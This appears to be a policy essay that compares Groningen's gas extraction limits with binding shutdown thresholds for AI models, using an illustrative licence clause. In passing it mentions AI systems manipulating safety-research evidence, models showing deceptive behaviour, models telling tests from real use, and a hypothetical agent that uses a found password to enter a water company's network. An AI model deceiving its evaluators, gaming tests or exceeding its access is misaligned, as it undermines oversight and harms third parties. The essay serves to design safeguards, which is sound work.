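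Competing AI developers depend on the same scarce chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "pause button" that would use the chip supply to prevent training runs above a set size. Governments could track advanced chips from the factory to the buyer, license large users, and require hardware that enforces a limit. This would be the closest equivalent to the valves at Groningen. The researchers acknowledge that some of the hardware isn't ready and that the political will may not exist. The limit would also need regular revision as algorithms improve.

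### From small harms to large ones

AI has no known equivalent of the law that links small earthquakes to large ones. Al Ramiah and colleagues contrast AI with aviation, where engineers can calculate risk from historical data and known types of failure. They add that tests for dangerous abilities can't cover failures nobody has thought of. A regulator therefore can't calculate how far below an unacceptable harm to set a limit, the way researchers have for geothermal wells. Developers can always object that the chosen number is arbitrary.

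But knowing the law that earthquakes follow did not lead to an early stop at Groningen, where officials misread the statistics for years. AI deployment should have a limit even without such a law, and if anything the margin should be wider, because nobody knows how much worse the next incident could be.

A wide safety margin also has drawbacks. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data leave people exposed to harm. Groningen is an example of waiting too long, so anyone who learns only from it will probably underestimate the risk of acting too early.

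### A disaster in slow motion

The Parliamentary Committee of Inquiry into Natural Gas Extraction in Groningen called the earthquakes a "disaster in slow motion". The damage built up over decades and has affected as many people as live in Leiden and Alkmaar combined. The 2012 earthquake at Huizinge was a warning, and the government still had time to act on it before anything worse happened.

An AI disaster might come without the kind of warning that earthquakes gave at Groningen. One of the thresholds in Anthropic's policy covers help with weapons that could cause an event as bad as COVID-19 or worse. A limit that depends on the severity of the first such event would come too late to prevent it. Advance limits on abilities or near misses are therefore more important for AI than they were for gas, and Groningen's method of tightening restrictions after each shock is a poor model.

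The wider reach of the harm also changes the politics. Several people told the Committee of Inquiry that the government would have reacted much sooner if the earthquakes had struck the densely populated Randstad in the west, where The Hague is. A global danger would threaten ministers and executives too. But a country that stops its own developers would bear the cost alone and share the benefit with the whole world, which gives each country a reason to wait for others to stop first.

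Much of the harm AI does today builds up gradually, one person at a time. Chatbots that fail to discourage self-harm are an example, and each case is easy to overlook from a distance, as cracked walls in Groningen were. The comparison holds fairly well for such harms, and a limit on the trend could give a useful warning before the total becomes very large.

### Models that nobody can recall

Some developers publish their AI models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own computers. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that a developer can't recall such an open-weight model after release, and that users can bypass its built-in safeguards.

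Bengio and colleagues explain that websites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can remove a dangerous model, which stops many casual users. But a determined person can get a copy from somebody who has already downloaded it. The developer can publish a safer version, but can't make people switch to it.

Earthquakes continued after the Groningen field closed, but they should become rarer. By contrast, an AI model downloaded before a shutdown does not wear out, and it may even become more dangerous as people build better tools for it.

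Open-weight models are also only months behind the best closed ones. Since January 2026 the average gap on Epoch AI's general index of ability has been four months. For hacking, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at six to seven months as of October. The UK's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

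These gaps limit what a stop by the leading companies can achieve. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the Critical level for hacking, in September 2026. If the gap stays at six to seven months, people will be able to download a model with similar hacking ability in March or April 2027, and OpenAI's safeguards will not apply to it. This is only an extrapolation, and a limit that made the leaders wait might also slow the followers if they learn from the leaders' work. But on current trends, a limit that covers only closed models would provide little more than some months to repair vulnerable systems.

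A limit could cover open-weight models too if it applied before publication. Tech Policy Press' *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that safety reviews have no force unless governments ban models that fail them. It also quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng's objection that weights spread around the world within minutes, so an American ban would stop only law-abiding Americans. Peng is right about weights that are already public, but before publication only the developer has them. There are few developers to regulate, because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train. The harder problem is that many of the strongest open-weight models come from China, where an American or European rule doesn't apply.

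Such a limit would also have drawbacks. UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* calls these models the "lifeblood" of open research and says that they reduce market concentration. People can adapt them to minority languages or run them without sending private data to a company. Restricting all of them would sacrifice these benefits even for models that pose little danger.

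One way to judge a new AI release is by how much danger it adds to what is already available. Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of small, acceptable increases can add up to a large one. Groningen's yearly decisions had a similar weakness, since no single year's extraction looked decisive. A limit on the total danger would avoid this problem, although the total would be harder to measure.

A developer controls even a closed model only as long as nobody steals the weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that data centres may not withstand the best-equipped attackers.

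### A field in decline and an industry that is growing

By the time the Dutch cabinet decided to close Groningen, the budget depended much less on the field. The state's income from natural gas had fallen from 15.3 billion euros in 2013 to 3.2 billion in 2017, and the economy had recovered. The Committee of Inquiry concluded that the same decision would have hurt public finances far more a few years earlier.

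Delay made closing Groningen cheaper, but it will probably make halting AI more expensive, because reliance on AI is growing. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at more than $65 billion. Bengio and colleagues reported in February that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, and that in some countries more than half the population used AI. A limit on AI is easier to agree on now than it will be once hospitals or banks can't work without the technology.

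This difference matters less for models that are still in development. At Groningen, leaving gas in the ground meant somebody had to do without it or find a replacement. If a developer halts the training or release of a new model, people can keep using the existing ones. They miss an improvement that may be valuable, but nobody depends on it yet.

Users of an existing model often have alternatives too. Cloutier and colleagues think open-weight models such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow. This weakens the argument that society can't do without a particular model. But people who want to misuse the model may switch to the same alternatives.

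Groningen also gives a reason to check claims that a service is indispensable. Harry van der Meijden, a former head of SodM, told the Committee of Inquiry that each cut he advised turned out to be feasible, although the ministry had described supply as much less flexible. The Committee found no sign that the ministry had actively looked for ways to manage with less gas before 2018. An AI company that says its customers can't cope with an interruption should be able to show that somebody has tested this.

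### Where AI is easier to stop

Most people use the leading closed models through the developer's or a cloud company's computers, so the provider can cut off access or change a safeguard for everyone at once. In June 2026, Anthropic switched off two models on the evening it received the US government's order. At Groningen, operators could also close a valve quickly, but the rock took about six months to respond.

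A shutdown rule for a hosted model can therefore be based on clearer evidence, such as a confirmed intrusion, instead of a forecast of danger half a year ahead. Shutting the model down at that point would still prevent most of the later harm.

A company can also restart a model within hours if an alarm proves false, whereas a gas well may not survive years of standing idle. Customers of a hosted model still lose money during an interruption, and they may leave if the service is unreliable. But mistakenly stopping a model for two days does much less damage than mistakenly closing a gas field, so the shutdown threshold for AI can be set lower, even though this causes more false alarms.

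These advantages apply only to harm that is still in progress. Switching off a model doesn't retrieve data an agent has copied or instructions somebody has saved. The company also has to notice the problem first, which took Anthropic about two months in the case of the false police tip.

### What the two cases have in common

The Dutch state lost revenue when it cut Groningen's production, whereas most governments have no comparable share in the revenue of AI companies. In January 2014 the minister of Economic Affairs, Henk Kamp, proposed a production cap of 40 bcm. According to the Committee of Inquiry, the finance minister, Jeroen Dijsselbloem, insisted on a higher cap and wrote that even a gradual reduction was "an enormous loss for the budget". The cabinet chose 42.5 bcm. Two years later the finance ministry decided against spending 500 million euros on a nitrogen plant, which made later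 cuts harder. AI companies have a similar conflict of interest, because they can stop deployment but would lose money by doing so. Governments may still hesitate to stop them because they want their own developers to lead.

Dutch law required NAM, as the operator, to study the dangers of its own work, and the Committee of Inquiry found that NAM seldom asked outsiders to check its assumptions. AI developers likewise run most of the tests on their own models, but they also face a problem that NAM never had. Anthropic warns that AI systems may come to do much of the research behind a risk assessment, and may be able to manipulate the evidence. A company could then underestimate a danger it had no intention of hiding.

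The comparison holds only partly for regulators' powers. The ministry's mandate allowed the gas regulator, SodM, to close fields for compelling safety reasons, but it excluded Groningen, the field that endangered the most people, because Groningen was too important to the energy supply. In AI, bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute can test models and publish warnings, but can't order a company to stop. The European Commission can have a model withdrawn from the European market, but nobody yet knows whether it would do so if much of Europe's economy relied on that model.

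The people of Groningen carried the risk and received little of the money. From 1995 the state put part of the gas revenue into a fund for economic development, and the Committee of Inquiry cites an estimate that only about 1 percent of the fund's spending up to 2006 went to the northern Netherlands. AI differs in that hundreds of millions of users benefit from it directly. But Bengio and colleagues estimate that fewer than one in ten people in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America use it, and a pandemic or a large cyberattack would reach those regions too. As in Groningen, many of the people at risk have no say in the decision.

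### One case, chosen for its ending

A more general objection is that Groningen is a single, unusual case, which people study because its closure was late and famous. Someone looking for a late closure among 100 industries with written limits would find one whether 10 of them stopped too late or 90 did. We can therefore learn almost nothing from Groningen about how often such limits work.

Choosing Groningen as the case could mislead in two directions. Limits that worked early rarely become famous, so studying a notorious late closure could make limits seem less effective than they are on average. But Groningen did eventually close, and studying only closures leaves out activities that continued despite serious harm, which could make societies seem better at stopping than they are.

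It is also hard to tell which cause mattered most, and a single case can't show which were necessary, because so much changed at once. Between 2013 and 2018, the Council of State overturned the minister's decisions, gas revenue fell and public anger grew. In 2017 a court ordered prosecutors to investigate whether NAM was criminally liable. The Committee of Inquiry calls this investigation a "game changer", because Shell and ExxonMobil no longer wanted NAM to be responsible for the consequences of extraction. That year, before the earthquake at Zeerijp, both companies had plans for ending extraction.

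Still, a single case can disprove a general claim, and Groningen shows that good measurements and clear limits don't guarantee a timely stop. It also shows in unusual detail how the delays came about, because the Committee obtained 631,500 digital documents and held 69 public hearings. Outsiders know about AI companies' decisions mostly from what the companies choose to publish.

Groningen never had a binding limit, so it can't show whether one would have worked better. The published injection projects are a more direct test, but they are few and not a fair sample. A fairer test would be to list permits with binding limits, without first looking at how each project ended, and then count how many operators crossed a limit and how many of those stopped.

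## How could a shutdown threshold for AI be written so that it binds?

A shutdown threshold binds if crossing it automatically triggers a restriction, and if someone other than the developer measures whether it has been crossed and decides when the restriction ends. Legislators could write such a threshold now for a hosted model, which runs on the provider's computers, if they based it on something the model has done. A threshold based on dangerous abilities is harder to write, because tests of abilities are less reliable and restricting one developer doesn't restrain the others.

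### Why give up the freedom to choose?

A government may gain a good deal by binding itself to a rule, even though it will know more when somebody crosses the limit than it did when it wrote the rule, and could decide to stop then without one. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) explains that people act on what they expect the government to do later, and a government that decides case by case gives them the wrong expectations.

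One of Kydland and Prescott's examples is a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. If people knew that the government would never build dams there, they would stay away. But once the houses exist, protecting them is the best choice. People foresee this, so they build, and the government pays for the dams. Each decision is reasonable when the government makes it, yet the outcome is worse than if a law had banned building from the start. Economists call this time inconsistency. Kydland and Prescott found the same pattern in inflation. If people expect a government to accept higher prices in order to reduce unemployment, they allow for that in advance, and the country gets more inflation without any drop in unemployment.

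AI services could create a similar trap. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model turns out to be dangerous and leaving it on would cause 6 billion euros of harm. Switching it off would cost its users 10 billion if they have no backup and 2 billion if they do, and the backup costs 1 billion. Without a rule, users don't buy the backup, because they know the government won't impose a loss of 10 billion to avoid a harm of 6 billion. The model stays on, and society loses 6 billion. If the law makes a shutdown certain, users buy the backup and the total loss is 3 billion. Groningen's late nitrogen plants fit the same pattern.

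This argument holds only if people's earlier choices depend on what they expect the government to do, and those choices affect the outcome. If either condition fails, deciding case by case is just as good in Kydland and Prescott's model. Both conditions seem to hold for AI, since customers can arrange backups and developers can prepare safeguards, and both groups will do more if they believe a stop is coming. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that rules work by making policymakers' announcements credible.

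Kydland and Prescott therefore preferred simple rules, so that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them. They also wanted rules to be slow to change except in an emergency, and suggested that new rules might take effect only after two years.

### Where rigid rules fail

Milton Friedman wanted the money supply to grow by a fixed percentage every year. As the economics blog Uneasy Money explains, this rule would probably supply too much or too little money at any given time, because the public's demand for cash varies. A shutdown threshold, like any rule, can only be as good as the indicator it uses, and AI indicators go out of date faster than most.

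Holden Karnofsky helped develop the first AI safety policies of this kind in 2023, then led the rewrite in which Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) writes that declaring a model past the next thresholds would have forced Anthropic to pause or slow down on its own. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that its models lacked the relevant abilities, although he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions.

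Some of the required safeguards were also unachievable. Karnofsky saw no way to protect models in time against theft by the best-equipped states without a pause that might last years. Staff found these goals daunting and abstract, and lost the urgency they had felt in earlier preparations. The requirement to make models resistant to jailbreaks, however, was difficult but achievable, and it led many departments to work together on something they might otherwise have neglected.

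Karnofsky's most serious objection concerns what he calls the "grey zone", in which a company can show neither that a risk is low nor that it is high. More than nine months after Anthropic had strengthened its protections for Claude Opus 4, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk from biological weapons was high, despite a large randomised trial. Karnofsky expects such periods to be long, and thinks a company that paused alone during one would mostly seem to be raising a false alarm.

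He is defending his own decision, but his admission about the pressure is credible because it doesn't flatter his employer. The pressure arose because the company that measured the danger would also have borne the cost of stopping. Anthropic reduced the pressure by removing the requirement to stop. Having someone else measure the danger would also have reduced it, while keeping the requirement. GovAI thought it was better to be open about the change than to keep a promise the company would not follow, but also that the promise had made releasing an unsafe model more embarrassing.

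Measurements can still be ambiguous when an outsider makes them, so any rule has to settle in advance whether an ambiguous result triggers a shutdown. A rule that requires proof of danger will rarely stop anything in time.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that people should also honour the limits they would have written a few years ago. Its example is an imagined 2020 rule that requires a pause if an AI system shows what looks like deceptive behaviour, which models have since done. This is a fair warning that people get used to things that would once have alarmed them. But that condition is so vague that a weak and harmless model could have triggered the pause. Limits need to be revised regularly, on dates fixed in advance so that nobody revises them just because a model is about to cross one.

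### What people have proposed for AI

Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) describes the basic form of such a threshold. An if-then commitment names a dangerous ability, which serves as the tripwire, and the safeguards that must be in place once a model has it. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer has to wait until they are.

In his main example, the tripwire is a model's ability to guide a malicious person to a substantial chance of making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon of mass destruction. He suggests that "substantial" might mean above 10 percent for someone with a college education, perhaps 50,000 dollars and six months, but no deep expertise. Developers could offer a model past this point only if a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice from it. They could keep the model at all only if they stored it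 so securely that terrorists were very unlikely to steal it.

The approach appeals to people who disagree about when such models will arrive, since a commitment requires little until one does. Developers would do the measuring at first. Karnofsky expected outside audits to follow and regulators to eventually make the tested commitments compulsory. He thought the approach was less suited to harms that build up through many small incidents, because they are hard to anticipate.

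The level of the threshold also needs a justification. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes starting from how much harm society accepts, as British nuclear regulation does. British regulators treat the yearly risk of death that a plant poses to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those limits, many industries require operators to reduce the risk until further measures would cost far more than they are worth. For AI, researchers would trace how a capability could lead to harm, then set the threshold at the level of capability where the risk would become unacceptable.

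Karnofsky's 10 percent shows why this step matters. If each attempt has that chance of success and five people a year try with the help of such a model, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41 percent a year. If one person tries every ten years, it is about 1 percent. The model's ability is the same in both cases, but the risk differs by a factor of about forty, and nobody has a good estimate of the number of attempts. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them, and want companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable.

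*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) favors setting "good, not perfect" limits over waiting for better estimates. It would place a limit where a model substantially increases a risk, before the increase becomes severe. If the developer plans to publish the model's weights, the limit might be halfway to a human expert's ability.

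They also offer two ways to handle uncertain test results. Suppose the limit is a 10-point increase in novices' success rate at a laboratory task. In a trial, 10 of 100 people succeed without the model and 16 of 100 with it. The best estimate is an increase of 6 points, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −3 to 15. The model passes if the rule uses the best estimate, but fails if the whole interval has to be below the limit. With 1,000 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would shrink to between 3 and 9 points, and the model would pass under both rules. The stricter rule therefore gives the developer a reason to pay for a larger trial, whereas a small, uninformative trial may be enough to pass under the looser one.

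Some campaigners want countries to ban certain things outright. Jackson and colleagues trace this idea to the treaties against chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines. They also mention the Global Call for AI Red Lines, whose signatories want clear, verifiable limits on universally unacceptable risks. Jackson and colleagues warn that most existing AI thresholds use terms too vague to enforce consistently, such as "meaningful uplift" for help with biological weapons.

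*Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* describes a treaty that countries would sign now, with obligations that would begin if somebody found a red-line ability in a model. The proposal assumes that signatories would check on one another out of self-interest. A critic replied that they would be racing to the brink and hoping they could stop there. The objection is good unless the countries build the means of checking before they need them.

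*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) sets out a plan that, like the "pause button" proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues, would use control of the chip supply to prevent training runs above a set size. Governments would also move large groups of chips into monitored data centres and restrict research that would undermine the limit. People could keep using existing models. Rival countries would inspect each other's sites, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under the START nuclear treaties.

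Barnett would restrict training because it is much easier to control than the use of a trained model. A model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. Deleting a model therefore can't assure other countries that a shutdown is hard to reverse, the way cementing a gas well can.

| Proposal | Who measures | Who decides | Who enforces |
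|---|---|---|---|
| If-then commitments | Developers, later with outside auditors | Developers, later regulators | Nobody outside the company at first, later regulators |
| Risk thresholds | Developers estimate risks and test abilities | Ideally regulators set the acceptable risk | Possibly a regulator with a veto |
| Intolerable-risk thresholds | Developers and expert testers | Regulators, after wide consultation | Regulators |
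| International red lines | Countries check one another | The countries that sign | The same countries, by means not yet settled |
| Limit on computing power | Inspectors and monitoring devices on chips | Governments by agreement | Governments, in extreme cases by force |

These proposals could work together. An acceptable level of risk justifies a limit, a capability threshold makes the limit testable, and control of computing power could extend it to every developer. The international parts depend on agreements that don't exist, but a single country can already bind the companies that offer hosted models to its people.

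### Small restrictions first

Stelling and colleagues gave one developer only 25 percent for a promise to "pause development when necessary", because the developer had not specified what would trigger the pause or how it would proceed. Matching the size of the restriction to the strength of the evidence would help make a threshold binding.

If a restriction costs C, prevents harm H when the alarm is true, and the alarm has probability p of being true, the restriction is worthwhile when p × H is greater than C, or

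p > C / H.

Suppose that disconnecting a model from other computer systems for two days costs 20 million euros and would prevent 500 million euros of harm if the alarm is true. Disconnecting it is worthwhile if the alarm has more than a 4 percent chance of being true. If withdrawing the model completely costs 300 million euros and would prevent the same harm, that chance has to be more than 60 percent. A rule can therefore require a light restriction on suspicion alone and a full stop only after confirmation.

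Hosted models allow several steps of this kind. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what a host can do after release, including capping how fast customers can use the model, revoking access, updating safeguards and withdrawing the model altogether. It also ranks systems by independence, from those that only answer prompts to those that can acquire resources or change how they run. A provider could move a model down this scale, so that it still answers questions but can no longer act on other systems. Each limit needs to trigger one definite restriction, unlike Groningen's levels, which had overlapping lists of measures.

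The restriction should also be the default, as a pause is under OpenAI's 30-minute rule. If an official hesitates, the restriction then stays in place, and the company has to make the case for lifting it. But an official might never get round to lifting a restriction, or might keep it to punish a company. The authority should therefore have to answer the company by a deadline, and the company should have a right to appeal to a court.

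### Who measures, and with how much margin

Toh and Jain compare three ways of assigning models to risk levels. Developers can do it quickly, but nobody checks them. Regulators have more authority but are slow and use coarse categories. Toh and Jain recommend the third option, an independent evaluation body such as a national AI safety institute. Karnofsky's account of the pressure at Anthropic is a good reason to agree. The body would need direct access to logs and models, and income that doesn't depend on the approval of the developer it evaluates.

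The limit also has to allow for the time a response takes. If an ability doubles every d months and the response takes t months, the limit should be no higher than the dangerous level multiplied by 2^(−t/d). Suppose models become dangerous when they can complete hacking tasks that take an expert 40 hours, the length of task they can complete doubles every four months, and safeguards take six months to build. The limit should then be at most 40 × 2^(−1.5), or about 14 hours. If the doubling time is uncertain, the limit should be lower. Cutting off a hosted model takes only hours, so a limit that triggers only that response needs hardly any margin.

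### Exceptions, restarts and revisions

A loosely worded exception can undo a rule. According to GovAI, Anthropic's first policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed weaker safeguards in a much more common situation, whenever a competitor passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent measures. A safer exception would name the users it covers, end on a fixed date and require an outside authority's consent.

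A rule for restarting should be just as specific, because restarts were the weak point at Pohang and Preston New Road. The rule could require a model's provider to find the cause of the failure and then the model to pass repeated tests of the same situation. Passing 300 independent tests without a failure would give 95 percent confidence that the model fails fewer than 1 percent of such tests. This is useful evidence, but models can sometimes distinguish tests from real use, and 1 percent is still a high failure rate for a service that handles millions of tasks.

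Limits on training compute need especially frequent revision. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the fastest rate, a tenfold safety margin would last only about seven months. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel lower the limit whenever a model reaches a known level of performance with less computing power than before. They note that the European Commission can already update its compute threshold without a full vote in parliament.

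Kydland and Prescott's two-year delay would be too slow for tightening such a limit, but it makes sense for loosening one. Regulators could tighten limits at once and loosen them only after a long notice period, and never while a restriction is in force. A limit that was too strict would then be slow to correct, so regulators should start with the limits they can defend best.

### Keeping the stop affordable

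A provider could make a stop less disruptive by keeping its previous model ready to take over. Twice a year, it could switch a sample of customers, including hospitals and banks, to the old model for a day to test whether they can manage. The backup should not share the fault that caused the stop, so for some customers it may have to come from another company or be a procedure that works without AI.

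### An illustrative clause

The following clause is an illustration that no government or company has adopted, and its numbers would need testing. It would be part of a law or the provider's licence, so that a court could enforce it.

- **Indicator.** An unauthorised entry occurs when an AI agent on the provider's computers gets into somebody else's computer system without permission. An independent monitoring body reads the provider's logs and counts the entries. Several entries with one cause count as one.
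- **First limit.** The monitoring body receives an alert and can't rule out an unauthorised entry within two hours. Within four hours of the alert, the provider cuts the model off from all outside systems. Customers can still ask it questions.
- **Second limit.** The monitoring body confirms two entries with separate causes within 90 days, or one entry into an essential service such as a hospital or water company. Within 24 hours, the provider withdraws the model and offers customers its previous one.
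- **Ending a restriction.** The first restriction ends as soon as the monitoring body finds that there was no unauthorised entry. Otherwise, a restriction lasts until the regulator lifts it in a published decision. The provider must first repair the cause, and the model must pass 300 tests of the same situation. The regulator answers a request within ten working days, and the provider can appeal.
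- **Exception.** The regulator may let a named hospital or emergency service keep using the model for seven days, once.
- **Enforcement.** If the provider misses a deadline, the companies that run its servers disconnect the model.
- **Other serious events.** The regulator may impose either restriction for up to 14 days after a serious event that crosses no limit, and must publish its reasons.

Suppose first that the alarm is true. At 2 pm on a Tuesday, the monitoring body receives an alert that an agent repairing a customer's software has used a password it found to enter a supplier's system. By 4 pm the body can't rule out an unauthorised entry, so the provider has until 6 pm to cut the model off from outside systems. At noon on Wednesday, investigators confirm that the agent also entered a water company's network. That crosses the second limit, and by noon on Thursday the provider has withdrawn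 the model. The provider needs three weeks to repair the fault and pass the tests. Nobody has to decide on Tuesday whether the evidence justifies interrupting a profitable service, a decision that OpenAI's on-call staff got wrong in June 2026. The cut-off doesn't recover anything the agent copied before 6 pm.

A false alarm might come at 3 am on a Saturday, when an agent enters a system belonging to a customer's subsidiary. The subsidiary gave permission by email, but the logs don't show it. At 7 am the provider cuts the model off from outside systems. The subsidiary confirms the permission at 9 am on Monday, and the restriction ends after 50 hours. Customers have lost a weekend of automated work, though they could still ask the model questions. This is tolerable a few times a year, and it gives providers a reason to record permissions properly. If it happened every week, customers would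 leave and the provider would lobby against the whole scheme. The regulator would then have to improve the alerts before the next scheduled review.

In the third case, the model gives farmers wrong instructions for mixing a pesticide, and eleven people die. No agent has entered another system, so the event crosses neither limit, just as the Westerwijtwerd earthquake crossed none at Groningen. The first restriction would not help because the danger is in the model's answers, so the regulator uses its power to act on other serious events to withdraw the model, and publishes its reasons the same day.

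That decision depends on judgement, as the American order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did, but the regulator publishes its reasons and the withdrawal ends within 14 days. The regulator can use its judgement to add to the automatic restrictions, but not to relax them. Within the 14 days, it must lift the withdrawal, find grounds in another law to continue it, or persuade the legislature to add an indicator for dangerous advice. Such an indicator would be harder to define than an unauthorised entry, because somebody would have to decide which wrong answers count and whether they caused the deaths.
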